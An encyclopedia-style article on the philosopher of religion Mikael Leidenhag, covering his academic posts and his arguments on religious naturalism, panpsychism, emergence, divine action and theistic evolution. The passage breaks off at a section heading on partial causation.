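# Mikael Leidenhag: career and work in the philosophy of religion

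## Career, posts and the ideas behind his work

Mikael Leidenhag is a Swedish philosopher of religion who works in Britain on the relation between theology and the natural sciences. His main subject is religious naturalism, the view that nature, without a supernatural God, deserves religious attitudes such as awe and reverence. He has written a critical book about it, and articles on mind, purpose in evolution, and divine action, the idea that God brings about particular events in the world. He has published a survey of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology.

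Leidenhag took his doctorate at the Faculty of Theology of Uppsala University. He already gave Uppsala as his address when he sent the journal *Forum Philosophicum* a paper on panentheism, the view that the world is in God while God is more than the world (Leidenhag 2014). His thesis, *Naturalizing God? A Critical Evaluation of Religious Naturalism*, appeared on 25 April 2016. In it he recommends that religious naturalists adopt panpsychism, the idea that mind is a basic feature of nature. He repeats this recommendation in his book *Naturalizing God?* (2021).

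Leidenhag then held two postdoctoral fellowships, at the University of Edinburgh from 2017 to 2019 and at Queen's University Belfast from 2019 to 2020, according to the University of St Andrews' biography, *Dr Mikael Leidenhag*. Theo-puzzles' *People*, a staff page from about 2021, lists a fellowship in science-engaged theology for the Edinburgh years. This was probably the same post under another name, since the University of Leeds, in *Science-engaged theology*, records its own projects under that heading for the same two years.

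In 2020 he moved to the University of St Andrews to help set up the St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology, which had been in planning since 2019. Brendan Wolfe was its principal editor and Steve Holmes chaired its editorial board, as the university announced in *University receives £3.4m Templeton Foundation grant*.

Since 2024 Leidenhag has been Research Associate (Grant Projects Development) at the Queen's Foundation for Ecumenical Theological Education in Birmingham, a college that serves several Christian churches. He supports its Centre for Research and Global Partnerships. He also remains an academic editor of the encyclopaedia. Both roles are listed in the St Andrews biography, which is undated but must be from 2024 or later. Other records are less current. In January 2026 the library catalogue RelBib, under *Leidenhag, Mikael*, still listed him as a fellow in Belfast, based on a web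 page that its cataloguers had consulted in November 2019.

### The encyclopaedia

The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology is an online reference work that is free for both readers and authors. Its founders, who explain their aims in the encyclopaedia's *About the project*, modelled it partly on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The John Templeton Foundation, an American charity that funds much of the research on science and religion, supported it with a grant of about £3.4 million, the largest that the St Andrews School of Divinity had ever won. Entries run to roughly 12,000 words, about the length of a long journal article, according to the university's *School of Divinity Hosts Ambitious Theological Encyclopaedia*.

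The encyclopaedia has sections for Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism, and the Christian section is the most advanced. Rebekah Dyer and Brendan Wolfe write in *Open-Access Theology* (2023) that its main principle is the internal perspective, which means that contributors write on matters that bear on their own religious commitments. These contributors discuss doctrines and concepts rather than describing believers from outside, as a sociologist would. The editors hope to reach students and their teachers, scholars in neighbouring fields, clergy, and general readers who want something more advanced than they can find elsewhere.

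Academic editors, who are researchers at about the level of a British lecturer or senior lecturer, do most of the day-to-day scholarly work. According to Dyer and Wolfe, they start from a basic concept such as faith and divide it by church, discipline or scholarly debate until they have the outline of an article. They then approach an author with a brief that lists what the article must cover but lets the author decide how to cover it. The author replies with an abstract and a table of contents, which the editors may want to discuss. The academic editor runs the anonymous review of the draft and continues to give specialist advice during copy-editing.

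Leidenhag is the encyclopaedia's Science and Theology Editor. Dyer and Wolfe describe the duties of academic editors only in general, but the St Andrews biography credits him with developing the encyclopaedia's engagement with the sciences. He has also contributed an entry, *Christianity and Religious Naturalism*. It does not quite fit the rule about internal perspectives, because he surveys and criticises Christian naturalism and devotes the last part to the position's problems.

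### Two research projects at St Andrews

Science-engaged theology uses particular scientific findings as a source for particular theological questions. A theologian studying how hope works in a person, for instance, has reason to read psychological research on hope. Joanna Leidenhag's encyclopaedia entry, *Science-Engaged Theology*, credits two St Andrews projects under the ethicist John Perry with trying to define and defend the term clearly.

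Mikael Leidenhag was first a fellow in this effort and then, around 2021, managing editor of theo-puzzles, a website run by the team of Perry's second project, New Visions in Theological Anthropology. Theological anthropology is the part of theology that deals with human beings. The university also lists him as project faculty on its science-engaged theology page, *People*.

He has also been a friendly critic of science-engaged theology. He was one of four scholars whom the journal *Zygon* invited to comment on Perry and Joanna Leidenhag's short book *Science-Engaged Theology*. His response, *Considering the Place of Apophaticism within Science-Engaged Theology* (2024), concerns apophatic theology, an old Christian tradition whose followers hold that nobody can fully comprehend God or describe God in positive terms. This tradition has played almost no part in debates about science and religion.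 That doesn't surprise him, because scholars in those debates like to build models from the latest science, for example of how God acts, and apophatic theologians distrust such models. Science-engaged theology seems to him more hospitable to apophaticism because its standards for theological knowledge are more flexible, but he asks whether it is as free of excessive deference to science as Perry and Joanna Leidenhag intend. In a follow-up article in *Theology and Science*, *Can there be an apophatic science-engaged theology?* (2024), he argues that the two are compatible and can help each other.

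His other St Andrews project is Godless Religion, led by Oliver Crisp, the university's Professor of Analytic Theology, and Dani Jansen. According to Crisp's university profile, *Professor Oliver Crisp*, the project has $2 million in Templeton funding for 2026 to 2029, after a planning grant for 2024 to 2026. In their call for proposals, *Godless Religion*, Crisp and Jansen say it studies Americans who are "done" with organised religion, as well as people who call themselves religious but not spiritual. They ask whether people leave because of unsolved problems in Protestant theology itself, and devote a year each to autonomy, authority and what they call Christian pessimism.

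The University of St Andrews lists Leidenhag as one of eight project partners, alongside psychologists, philosophers and theologians, but does not describe his task. The likely link to his own work is one of the groups the project planned to study. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *Godless Religion*, these were people who stay in their churches but give up theological realism, the belief that talk about God refers to something that exists independently of the talk. Several of the religious naturalists Leidenhag has studied are Christians of this kind. The American theologian Charley Hardwick, for example, holds that a complete list of what exists would not include God, and that a person who says "God exists" expresses a way of seeing and living life.

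### Where he publishes

*Zygon: Journal of Religion and Science* is the main journal in Leidenhag's field. It is peer-reviewed and free to read, and it draws theologians, philosophers and some scientists. It published his 2019 article on theistic evolution and intelligent design, as well as his comment on science-engaged theology. *Sophia* has a more purely philosophical readership, interested in the philosophy of religion and in non-Western traditions. *Is panentheism naturalistic?* (2015) appeared in *Forum Philosophicum*, a philosophy journal from the Ignatianum, the Jesuit university in Kraków. The paper is in the issue for 2014, but its record gives the publication date as 28 May 2015, so citations differ by a year.

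Outside the encyclopaedia, Leidenhag writes almost entirely for other academics. *Religion Compass*, which published his transhumanism survey, specialises in overviews for students and for scholars new to a topic, so its articles are more likely to summarise a debate than to make an original argument. State University of New York Press published *Naturalizing God?*, a 271-page book for specialists and graduate students.

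Mikael Leidenhag's work can be confused with that of Joanna Leidenhag, now at the University of Leeds, who also writes on emergence, panpsychism and science-engaged theology and has published in *Zygon* too. She alone wrote "A Critique of Emergent Theologies" (2016), "The Revival of Panpsychism and its Relevance for the Science-Religion Dialogue" (2019) and the book *Minding Creation* (2021), which theo-puzzles lists under her name. She is interested in what panpsychism can do for the Christian doctrine of creation, whereas he came to it through the difficulties of religious naturalism. They have also written together on the Pentecostal theologian Amos Yong's use of emergence.

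### The basic concepts

Six terms recur throughout Leidenhag's arguments, and philosophers use several of them in more than one sense.

**Naturalism** is the view that nature is all there is, or that nothing outside nature acts in it. If a patient recovers from pneumonia against her doctors' expectations, a naturalist looks for the cause in the drugs or her immune system and, if neither explains it, in some natural process that nobody has yet identified. Someone who believes in a God who exists beyond nature but never interferes with it is a naturalist only by the second definition. Some theologians who call themselves naturalists rely on this difference between the definitions.

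**Supernaturalism** is the belief in something beyond nature, which for Christians is a creator of the physical world who does not depend on it. A supernaturalist can accept everything the doctors report about the patient and still believe that God may have healed her, without having to believe that God did.

Reduction means accounting for a thing entirely through its parts and the laws that govern them. The standard example is the temperature of a gas, which can be explained entirely by the average energy of its molecules' motion. Reductive naturalists expect that minds and values can, in principle, be explained in the same way. Willem Drees, a Dutch philosopher of religion whose work Leidenhag discusses at length, distinguishes the claim that all things consist of the same constituents from the claim that physics offers the best available description of those constituents. Drees adds that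 some phenomena may call for concepts that physics lacks. Promises, for example, are made by physical creatures, but nobody would try to explain what a promise is in terms of particle physics. Leidenhag calls reductive naturalism "monistic" and the non-reductive kind "pluralistic".

**Emergence** is the idea that complex systems have new properties, and perhaps new causal powers, that their parts lack. In his encyclopaedia entry, Leidenhag illustrates this with an example from the biologist Ursula Goodenough. A water molecule consists only of two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, but when water freezes, the molecules can form a snowflake, with a shape that no single molecule has.

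Weak emergence, as Leidenhag uses the term, requires only that reality has levels and that we cannot understand the higher ones in the terms we use for the lower ones. Defenders of strong emergence add that something new enters the world, usually a new power to make things happen. They often speak of downward causation, in which a whole acts on its own parts, as when a woman's decision to wave moves the molecules in her arm. A snowflake does not require strong emergence, because the way water molecules bond explains its six-sided shape. The case for strong emergence has to rest on harder examples, above all consciousness.

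**Panentheism** is the view that the world is in God but God is also more than the world, whereas pantheism holds that God and the world are identical. Some panentheists picture the universe as God's body. A person lives and acts through her body but is not merely a collection of organs, and they think God lives and acts through the universe in a similar way. The biochemist and theologian Arthur Peacocke used systems theory to develop this idea, proposing that God influences the world as a whole and, through the whole, its parts. Many panentheists see this as a way to keep divine action without miracles. Jerome Stone, a leading religious naturalist, says this does not make them naturalists, because their God remains distinct from the universe.

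**Panpsychism** is the view that mind or experience is a basic feature of nature, present in some form throughout it. On this view, even an electron has a very simple kind of experience, without thoughts, memories or wishes. Panpsychists and emergentists agree that human consciousness is real and has a long evolutionary history, but they disagree about how that history began. Emergentists hold that matter had no experience until some systems became complex enough to produce it, and they have to explain how this happened. Panpsychists think experience was present from the start, so they have to explain instead how the faint experience in simple things is related to the rich experience of a human being.

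## Religious naturalism and the panpsychist alternative

In *Naturalizing God?* Leidenhag examines eight religious naturalists, finds serious problems in their accounts of nature and of religion, and therefore recommends panpsychism to them. The book keeps the subtitle of his 2016 dissertation and follows much the same order. He asks what these thinkers mean by nature, then what they mean by religion, and then turns to naturalistic, theistic and panpsychist alternatives. The visible change is in the last chapter, which takes up teleology, or purpose in nature, a subject the dissertation's abstract does not mention. Leidenhag had published an article on it in 2019.

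### What religious naturalists believe

Religious naturalists usually start from the success of science, which in their view leaves nothing for a supernatural God to explain. Many add that Christians have treated the earth as a stock of resources for human use, and that people would take better care of it if they held it sacred. Jerome Stone also mentions the relief of not having to wonder why God allows bad things to happen.

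Willem Drees is among the strictest religious naturalists about physics, but he doubts that science can answer every question, because scientists always study the universe from inside and cannot say why it exists or why it has its most basic structure. He thinks such "limit-questions" can prompt wonder and gratitude. Leidenhag notes in his encyclopaedia entry that Drees has objected to the label "religious naturalist" and prefers "science-inspired naturalist".

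Ursula Goodenough finds mystery in what nature produces. In *The Sacred Depths of Nature* (1998), she invites readers to respond to evolution and cell biology with reverence and wants people to create new forms of religion around that response. Stuart Kauffman, who studies complexity in biology, argues in *Reinventing the Sacred* (2008) that nobody could predict the course of life on earth, even in principle. He proposes "God" as a name for nature's creativity.

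In *Religious Naturalism* (2018), Leidenhag classes Drees and Charley Hardwick as monistic naturalists and most of the others, including Goodenough and Kauffman, as pluralistic naturalists. His central argument is that both groups fail, for opposite reasons.

### The dilemma

A naturalist has to account for three features of thought and action. If a man sees a dark sky, thinks it will rain and takes his umbrella, he acts because of what he thinks, which is agency. His thought is about rain, and philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. His thought would also be mistaken if the day stayed dry. Leidenhag uses the term semantic normativity for the fact that thoughts and words have standards of correctness.

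Against monistic naturalists, the argument runs as follows:

1. Everything consists of the constituents that physics describes, and the physical facts settle all other facts.
2. People act for reasons, and their thoughts are about things and can be mistaken.
3. A physical description covers causes and effects, but it contains no reasons, aboutness or mistakes.
4. Monistic naturalists must therefore deny these features or accept something that their inventory of the world leaves out.

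In the man's case, light reaches his eyes, neurons fire and muscles contract. None of the firings is correct or incorrect. Monistic naturalists can hardly deny the features, because they rely on them. In his encyclopaedia entry, Leidenhag cites the process theologian David Ray Griffin, who pointed out that Drees himself writes of moral effort and rational reflection.

Drees and Hardwick answer that the man's belief is a physical state, but that we need the vocabulary of beliefs and reasons to explain what he does. Leidenhag objects that this is still reductionism about what exists. That is true, but reducing something does not mean denying that it exists. Temperature is real even though it is molecular motion. Error is harder to explain, but some naturalists explain it through biological function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, for example, argues that a belief can go wrong in roughly the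 way a heart can fail to pump, because each has a function that it got from evolution or learning. Leidenhag's argument against the monists succeeds only if accounts of this kind fail.

Pluralistic naturalists accept reasons and thoughts as real, irreducible parts of nature. Their difficulty is different:

1. If the man's belief is real in its own right, it must make a difference to what happens.
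2. Physical processes in his brain and body already suffice to move his arm.
3. The belief therefore either does nothing of its own or contributes a power that is not physical.
4. A belief that does nothing cannot be his reason for acting, and a non-physical power brings back dualism, the division of the world into mind and matter that naturalists wanted to avoid.

A pluralist can reject the claim that physical processes suffice. Leidenhag has tested this and other escape routes in articles on individual thinkers.

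### Murphy and Flanagan

Nancey Murphy, a Christian philosopher, believes that human beings are wholly physical but that their minds cannot be reduced to neurology. Leidenhag criticized her position in *From emergence theory to panpsychism: a philosophical evaluation of Nancey Murphy's non-reductive physicalism*, published in *Sophia* on 13 September 2016. He argues that her examples do not show a whole acting on its parts. She also appeals to multiple realizability, the idea that different physical states can produce the same mental state, as when a human being and an octopus both feel pain. Leidenhag replies that this idea is neutral about what minds are, so it cannot show that they have causal powers. His last objection is that supervenience, the principle that there can be no mental difference without a physical one, is incompatible with strong emergence.

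Murphy had already argued in *Physicalism Without Reductionism* that physicalists need to rethink supervenience. On her account, circumstances matter as well as the brain. The same arm movement can be a bid at an auction or a greeting in the street, so a neurologist cannot identify a person's action from her nerves alone. But the auction room is physical too, so Leidenhag can add it to the physical base and repeat his objection.

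The philosopher Owen Flanagan, a more combative opponent, coined the name "new mysterians" for naturalists who think that humans will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He recommends combining what people report about their experience with the findings of psychology and neuroscience until the three accounts fit together. In *The Mysterianism of Owen Flanagan's Normative Mind Science*, Leidenhag (2018) argues that Flanagan fails to explain consciousness in physical terms and so becomes a mysterian himself.

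Flanagan's treatment of agency is one of the better naturalist replies to the dilemma. Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a hand whenever they felt like it while he recorded their brain activity. They became aware of the intention about 350 milliseconds after the brain began preparing the movement, and about 200 milliseconds before the muscles responded. Libet concluded that the brain starts the act unconsciously. Flanagan finds the result unsurprising, since a naturalist expects conscious decisions to have causes in the brain. The decision may still be the middle link between the preparation and the movement. By the same reasoning, the man's thought about rain can have physical causes and still move his arm. This doesn't explain why the middle link is conscious, which is Leidenhag's complaint. Flanagan thinks such critics set the standard too high, because physicists are content to infer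 unseen electrons from tracks in a cloud chamber.

The article also extends the argument to ethics. Flanagan wants to use neuroscience to find out how people flourish, for instance by studying whether meditation reduces anxiety. He admits that neuroscience cannot supply the values, and Leidenhag sees a second mystery there. Leidenhag is right that no brain scan can show that contentment is good. However, Flanagan also asks people to test their moral views against those of other cultures, which is an ordinary and not especially mysterious way of doing ethics.

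### Crosby and purpose in nature

Donald Crosby, who calls his position a "religion of nature", denies that the physical past determines everything that happens. He describes himself as a radical materialist and holds that everything that exists is matter or a function of matter, but he thinks matter is creative and behaves probabilistically. In his view, purposes appear only once evolution has produced conscious beings.

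In *Does naturalism make room for teleology?*, Leidenhag (2019) raises four objections. Because emergentists hold that nobody can predict purposes from their physical base, they cannot specify the physical conditions that produce a purpose, and Leidenhag asks what entitles them to call it natural. They also cannot explain why natural selection would produce nonphysical properties. If a mind has such properties, Crosby also needs a reason to regard it as a material thing and not as a hybrid. The fourth objection, which comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, is that if a purpose draws all its causal power from the brain, the brain alone produces the effects attributed to the purpose.

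Crosby could fairly answer the demand for physical conditions by saying that something can be natural even if no one can explain it yet. Doctors used aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and they had no reason to think it supernatural. His reply to Kim is weaker. If the brain's behaviour is partly a matter of chance, physics no longer dictates the man's movement, but he has no more control over it than he would if his neurons fired according to fixed laws.

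Leidenhag advises Crosby to follow Thomas Nagel, who suggests that purpose is basic to nature. Under this hypothesis, some laws favour the development of conscious life, in addition to the ordinary laws of cause and effect. Crosby rejects the idea because nature as a whole is not a conscious being. To make purpose in nature more plausible, Leidenhag borrows an argument from the philosopher David Oderberg. Evaporation has a function in the water cycle because it helps bring about the next stage. A stick that the current pins against a rock has no such function, even if the arrangement is stable. Geologists can also distinguish the effects of magma that belong to the rock cycle from those that do not, such as driving away a species of bird. Leidenhag infers that the functions exist in nature and not only in the way geologists talk.

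The inference is weak because people separate relevant from irrelevant causes whenever they have a question in mind. A fire investigator looks at the faulty wiring and ignores the oxygen, even though the fire has no purpose. Even if evaporation has a function, a large gap remains between that function and a man's desire to stay dry, and Leidenhag criticized Crosby for leaving just such a gap.

### The religious and ecological claims

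Leidenhag also doubts that religious naturalists have a distinct religious position. Richard Dawkins and Sam Harris, two prominent critics of religion, also express awe at the natural world, and Harris recommends a spirituality without religion. Kauffman concedes that logic does not force anyone to hold nature's creativity sacred, though he thinks it is wise to. Leidenhag replies that the religious interpretation then becomes a practical choice, which is hard to justify over a non-religious interpretation.

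Leidenhag also finds religious naturalism hard to separate from other positions. In an early book, Loyal Rue recommended a shared story centred on the living world and told his readers it was a noble lie. This brings Rue close to religious fictionalism, the view that religious stories are useful even if they are false. Drees and Gordon Kaufman put so much weight on the limits of human knowledge that, in Leidenhag's view, they cannot consistently rule out a supernatural God.

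Evil is a difficulty for Crosby because he regards nature as a whole as worthy of reverence, and nature includes parasites and earthquakes. He answers that nature cannot create without destroying. Leidenhag argues in *Naturalizing God?* that Crosby must in the end restrict his reverence to the forces that promote life. Leidenhag's conclusion follows only if reverence implies approval, which it need not, since sailors have revered the sea while knowing that it drowns people.

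The ecological argument depends on the same choice. Its supporters want people to see nature as valuable in itself, but Drees, as Leidenhag reads him, denies that moral values are objective, and Kauffman presents the sacred as something we choose. This would not trouble Karl Peters, who judges an idea of God by the behaviour it encourages, with ecological stability as the goal. A naturalist like Peters needs evidence that people who hold nature sacred treat it better, not proof that it is sacred. Michael Hogue, who reviewed Leidenhag's book in *Michael Leidenhag, Naturalizing God?* (2023), had also put the ecological side first in his own study of the movement.

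In his encyclopaedia entry, Leidenhag treats the same thinkers more gently. He mostly explains how they reinterpret Christian ideas. For Hardwick, salvation means receiving one's life as a gift and staying open to the future. Leidenhag also offers replies to several of his own criticisms. If critics say that so thin a faith is not really religious, a naturalist can ask who decides what counts as religious. Stone answers more modestly that nature does not satisfy all our longings, but it is all we have. Leidenhag still concludes that emergence is hard to reconcile with naturalism, but he does not recommend panpsychism.

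### The case for panpsychism

Leidenhag reaches panpsychism partly by elimination. Liberal naturalists allow more into nature than the sciences describe, and agnostic naturalists think the mind is natural in a way we cannot grasp. In his dissertation, he objects that neither group shows why we should prefer a naturalistic worldview to its rivals. He says pragmatic naturalists turn philosophical problems into agreements about the use of words. He thinks panentheists fail to avoid dualism, and that the theistic side of Fiona Ellis's attempt to unite naturalism with belief in God is unclear.

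Panpsychists have the metaphysical benefit of not having to explain how experience first arose or bring it in from outside nature. In *From emergence theory to panpsychism*, Leidenhag argues that panpsychism and emergentism can strengthen each other, and he does not ask emergentists to give up their whole view. The combination makes sense if complex minds emerge from simpler experience.

Leidenhag also claims that panpsychism has an ethical benefit. If every part of a forest has some inner life, the forest seems to be more than a supply of timber. The argument depends on a further premise, that whatever has experience matters morally. Even with that premise, it may protect the wrong things, such as electrons, which draining a wetland does not destroy. An environmentalist wants to save the wetland itself, with its birds and reeds, and has good reasons to do so without panpsychism.

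Kauffman's later work offers some support for the religious benefit, since he has explored panpsychism as a way to think about the sacred. But Joanna Leidenhag (2022), in *Panpsychism and God*, points out that philosophers have used panpsychism to support atheism, pantheism, panentheism and traditional belief in one God. A panpsychist can therefore decline a religious interpretation as freely as Kauffman's readers could, so Mikael Leidenhag's objection to Kauffman also applies to his own panpsychist proposal.

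Philosophers also dispute whether a panpsychist can remain a naturalist. Joanna Leidenhag has argued that consistent panpsychists should abandon naturalism for theism. Buckareff (2023), in *Should panpsychists be supernaturalists?*, replies that panpsychism and naturalism do not conflict. Mikael Leidenhag needs Buckareff to be right, because otherwise religious naturalists who accepted his repair would have to adopt the theism they had rejected.

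### The combination problem

The best-known objection to panpsychism is that it is hard to see how small minds could make up one large mind. In 1890 the psychologist William James imagined twelve men, each thinking of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However close together they stand, nobody is thinking the whole sentence. Likewise, if each particle in a man's brain has its own faint experience, it is unclear why there should also be a single person who experiences the dark sky.

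Leidenhag (2021), in *Grounding Individuality in Illusion*, counts this among the most pressing problems for panpsychists. He pairs it with the individuation problem, in which those who start from one universal mind must explain how separate minds come from it. The book has a section on metaphysical objections to panpsychism, but he evidently still considered the matter open, because in this article from the same year he turns for help to Advaita Vedānta, a Hindu philosophy that Śaṅkara systematised in the eighth century.

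Śaṅkara taught that only Brahman, pure consciousness without qualities or divisions, is ultimately real, and that each person's true self is identical with Brahman. Ignorance makes us seem separate. On this view there are no small minds to combine, and no ultimately separate selves to derive from the whole. Critics ask who is ignorant, and who suffers, if individuals do not ultimately exist. Leidenhag thinks Śaṅkara can answer them by saying that the individual is neither ultimately real nor wholly nonexistent, and that suffering is real at the level of ordinary experience.

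He does not think Śaṅkara can explain the illusion. If it belongs to Brahman, Brahman is not pure consciousness, and if it is something separate, Brahman is not the only ultimate reality. He therefore recommends Advaita to panpsychists as a promising line of thought but not as a solution they can simply adopt.

Even a solution to the combination problem would not solve Leidenhag's original problem. He faulted monistic naturalists for failing to account for agency, aboutness and error, but panpsychists add experience to the physical world. An electron's faint experience, if it has one, is presumably not about anything and cannot be mistaken. A panpsychist who explained how billions of such experiences combine into one mind would still have to explain how that mind came to have a thought about rain, and might have to use the explanation of a naturalist such as Millikan.

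## Emergence, divine action and evolution

Leidenhag's dilemma about the man and his umbrella has a counterpart in theology. If processes in the man's brain and body are enough to move his arm, his belief about the rain seems to play no part in moving it. Similarly, if natural causes are enough to produce everything that happens, God seems to have nothing left to do once the world exists. Suppose a woman prays for her sick son and he recovers. If God interrupted the disease, nature does not always follow its laws, and some theologians fear that scientists could then no longer rely on them. If God did not, it is unclear what God did. Theologians who conclude that God did nothing are left with deism, the view that God made the world and has not acted in it since.

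Since 2013, Leidenhag has argued against the many writers on science and religion who hope that emergence can help reconcile the two. He did so first in papers on emergence and panentheism, and later in a dispute about evolution.

### Emergence as evidence

In *The Relevance of Emergence Theory in the Science–Religion Dialogue* (2013), which he wrote as a doctoral student, Leidenhag examines two arguments for emergence. Stuart Kauffman and the theologian Philip Clayton start from the unpredictability of evolution, which they attribute to the way traits can acquire new uses. Feathers that once kept an animal warm, for instance, may later help it fly. Kauffman and Clayton think this unpredictability belongs to nature itself and does not merely reflect our ignorance.

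The other argument starts from language. Charley Hardwick describes stone slabs that the Anasazi people set up in New Mexico between 950 and 1150 as a solar marker. A physicist can explain the pattern of light on the slabs, but identifying them as a marker requires knowing what people used them for.

Leidenhag replies that neither argument establishes strong emergence, which requires new causal powers. The first shows a limit on what people can know, which is only weak emergence, and the second shows a limit on what they can say in the vocabulary of physics. A reductionist can accept both limits and still hold that only physical processes have causal power. The paper's whole case against emergence depends on the premise that limits of knowledge and language do not settle what exists.

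He also makes the bolder claim that weak emergence counts against strong emergence. He argues that if nobody can explain an emergent property, nobody can establish that it has causal powers. This goes too far. A meteorologist cannot predict a tornado a month ahead, but she can establish afterwards that it tore the roof off a barn. She cannot tell from the damage whether the tornado did anything beyond what its air molecules did, and Leidenhag needs only this more modest point.

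Leidenhag argues that even a proof of strong emergence would not give religious naturalists what they want. Scientists describe emergence without the word "God", and he thinks the word adds nothing to the description. Refuting reductionism would at most remove one obstacle to a religious view of the world. He therefore concludes that emergence has little metaphysical significance for the dialogue between science and theology.

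He suggests that religious naturalists should defend their religious language on practical grounds, because it encourages people to look after the ecosystem. "God" would still refer to something real, the evolutionary process. In *Naturalizing God?* he is much less sympathetic to such practical defences, including Kauffman's.

### Panentheism and dualism

Clayton and Arthur Peacocke combine emergence with the idea that the world is like God's body. A mind can affect a body without breaking any law of nature, so perhaps God can affect the world in the same way. Both also want to keep the naturalist principle that every event in nature has a natural cause.

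In the 2013 paper, Leidenhag argues that they cannot avoid dualism about reality as a whole, because a God who is more than the physical world must be a second kind of thing. This is true but is a weak objection, because Peacocke accepts a dualism between God and the world and rejects only dualisms within the world, as Leidenhag's own quotation from him in *Is panentheism naturalistic?* shows.

His argument about causes inside the world is much stronger, and he devotes most of the later paper to it. Clayton believes God may speak directly to people. Since scientists have found no fundamental laws of human behaviour, God could put a thought into a believer's mind without breaking any such law. Leidenhag replies that the thought would still come from God and not from a natural cause. David Ray Griffin says God persuades creatures and never forces them. But persuasion also changes what happens,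 as when a friend talks a man out of a bad investment.

If the panentheist says that God's acts differ in origin from ordinary events, it therefore follows that some events in nature do not have natural causes. If the acts do not differ, talk of divine action explains nothing, and Leidenhag invokes Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more than we need. This argument depends on the premise that an act of God must have a different origin from an ordinary event. Followers of Thomas Aquinas reject that premise because they believe that God can bring about an event through its natural causes.

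Leidenhag also objects to downward causation because a whole that determines the parts it depends on seems to cause itself. He infers that emergent things could have causal powers only if they drew them from outside nature. This does not follow if the whole acts on its parts a moment later. A panicking crowd, for example, can sweep along one of its members in the next second without causing itself. The emergentist would then face the earlier problem of showing that the crowd does more than its members do by pushing one another.

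Leidenhag advises panentheists to give up the naturalist principle and accept that God makes a difference to what happens in the world. He does not think this would ruin science. Physicists accept chance events in quantum mechanics, and Clayton himself believes that no natural law fully explains human decisions. Leidenhag later adds an example from the philosopher William Alston, who points out that doctors sometimes see recoveries they cannot explain and keep practicing medicine as before. These replies count against the claim that a single exception would make science impossible. They would not help researchers study the exceptions, because psychologists can observe many people making decisions but have no comparable way to study God's.

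Peacocke also worried that a God who broke his own laws would seem to be having second thoughts. Leidenhag answers that this depends on context. He agrees with David Hume that we should not believe a report that Queen Elizabeth I had risen from the dead, because the event would have no point. But Christians see a point in the resurrection of Jesus because of what they already believe about him.

### Amos Yong and the breath of God

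Amos Yong is a theologian in the Pentecostal movement, a branch of Christianity that emphasises direct experience of the Holy Spirit. He wants Pentecostals to take part in the dialogue between theology and science, and he adapts Clayton's theory of emergence to help them do so. In Genesis, God forms the first human from dust and breathes life into him. Yong reads this as a story about emergence, in which the human spirit arises from matter and continues to depend on it.

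Leidenhag and Leidenhag (2015), in *Science and Spirit*, object that if the spirit comes from God's breath, it does not emerge from the dust. On their reading, Yong describes two things with separate origins that act on each other, which is ordinary dualism. Yong also says that angels and demons supervene on material or sentient parts, but the Leidenhags reply that his spirits are too independent of matter for that. They also have a moral worry about the word "hierarchy", which scientists use only to order levels but which in theology can suggest that some creatures ought to have power over others.

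Two of Yong's former doctoral students, Bradnick and McCall (2018), defend him in *Making Sense of Emergence*, arguing that the Leidenhags take his use of Genesis too literally. In their view, the human spirit appeared through billions of years of evolution, once brains were complex enough, and God was at work in the whole process, so the breath was not a single event. They add that although God is not part of nature, his action is not supernatural as long as he works within nature's laws.

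This makes Yong more consistent, but it reopens the question of what the breath added to evolution. In their rejoinder, *The Unsuitability of Emergence Theory for Pentecostal Theology* (2018), Leidenhag and Leidenhag introduce the term "natural divine causation" for the idea that God and natural causes both fully explain the same event. They also argue that weak emergence, which Bradnick and McCall recommend to Yong, would require large theological concessions. Weak emergence would certainly leave his spirits without causal powers of their own. The Leidenhags end by urging theologians to recover the language of supernaturalism and dualism. This is consistent with Mikael Leidenhag's earlier papers, where he argued that theologians who rely on dualism should not call themselves naturalists, but did not argue that dualism is false.

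### Theistic evolution and intelligent design

Some bacteria swim by rotating a flagellum, a long tail with a tiny motor at its base. Michael Behe, a biochemist and a leading supporter of intelligent design, thinks Darwinian processes could not have produced certain structures of this kind. He and his allies infer that an intelligent cause was involved. Theistic evolutionists believe that God creates through evolution, so they expect biologists to find a natural history of the flagellum, and they see God's work in that history. Deborah Haarsma, president of the Christian organisation BioLogos, says people can perceive design in nature even when scientists have a complete natural explanation.

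In *The Blurred Line between Theistic Evolution and Intelligent Design*, Leidenhag (2019) argues that the two positions are less distinct than they look. His example is the origin of human beings, but the argument applies equally to the flagellum. If mutation and natural selection suffice to explain either, God is a second sufficient cause, and Jaegwon Kim's exclusion principle does not allow two independent and sufficient explanations of one event. If mutation and selection do not suffice, theistic evolutionists agree with Behe on the point that was supposed to divide them.

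One reply is that an event can have two sufficient causes, as when two assassins' arrows strike a man at the same moment. Leidenhag doubts that such cases are genuine. He adds that the assassins act independently, whereas God is supposed to act through the natural process.

He also considers the physicist Howard Van Till, who believes that God equipped the universe at the start with everything it needed to develop life. Leidenhag objects that if God fixed the results in advance, creatures contribute nothing of their own. This objection is mistaken, because a domino still knocks over the next one even if someone arranged the whole row. His other objection, that God would then be responsible for every evil, is harder to answer.

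Leidenhag says he is not defending intelligent design, which he considers scientifically and theologically problematic. Like Leidenhag, Murray and Churchill (2020) argue in *Mere Theistic Evolution* that the boundary between theistic evolution and intelligent design is less sharp than most scholars assume, although their main aim is to defend the compatibility of evolutionary theory with traditional Christianity.

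### Skogholt's reply

In *I Walk the Line*, Skogholt (2020) answers Leidenhag with Aquinas's distinction between primary and secondary causes. God, the primary cause, gives things their existence and powers, and creatures, as secondary causes, use those powers. Skogholt compares God's support of the universe to a television's electric cord, without which the programme would stop. On this view, biologists can give a complete scientific account of the flagellum without explaining why there is a universe in which bacteria can evolve.

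He also thinks that Leidenhag has applied Kim's argument the wrong way round. Kim argues that the mind depends on the brain and that the brain alone produces the effects. But theists believe that nature depends on God, so the argument gives them no reason to regard God as redundant.

In *The Problem of Natural Divine Causation and the Benefits of Partial Causation* (2020), Leidenhag replies that he does not object to theistic evolution as such, only to theologians who claim that God brings about particular events while natural causes suffice for all of them. Peacocke, for example, writes of events that would not have happened if God had not intended them. Leidenhag is right that Skogholt's distinction does not explain such events. The electricity keeps the picture on the screen, but it does not determine whether the detective catches the murderer. Skogholt's answer is enough for a theist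 who believes only that flagella evolved in a world that God sustains, but not for one who thinks God steered their evolution.

### Partial causation

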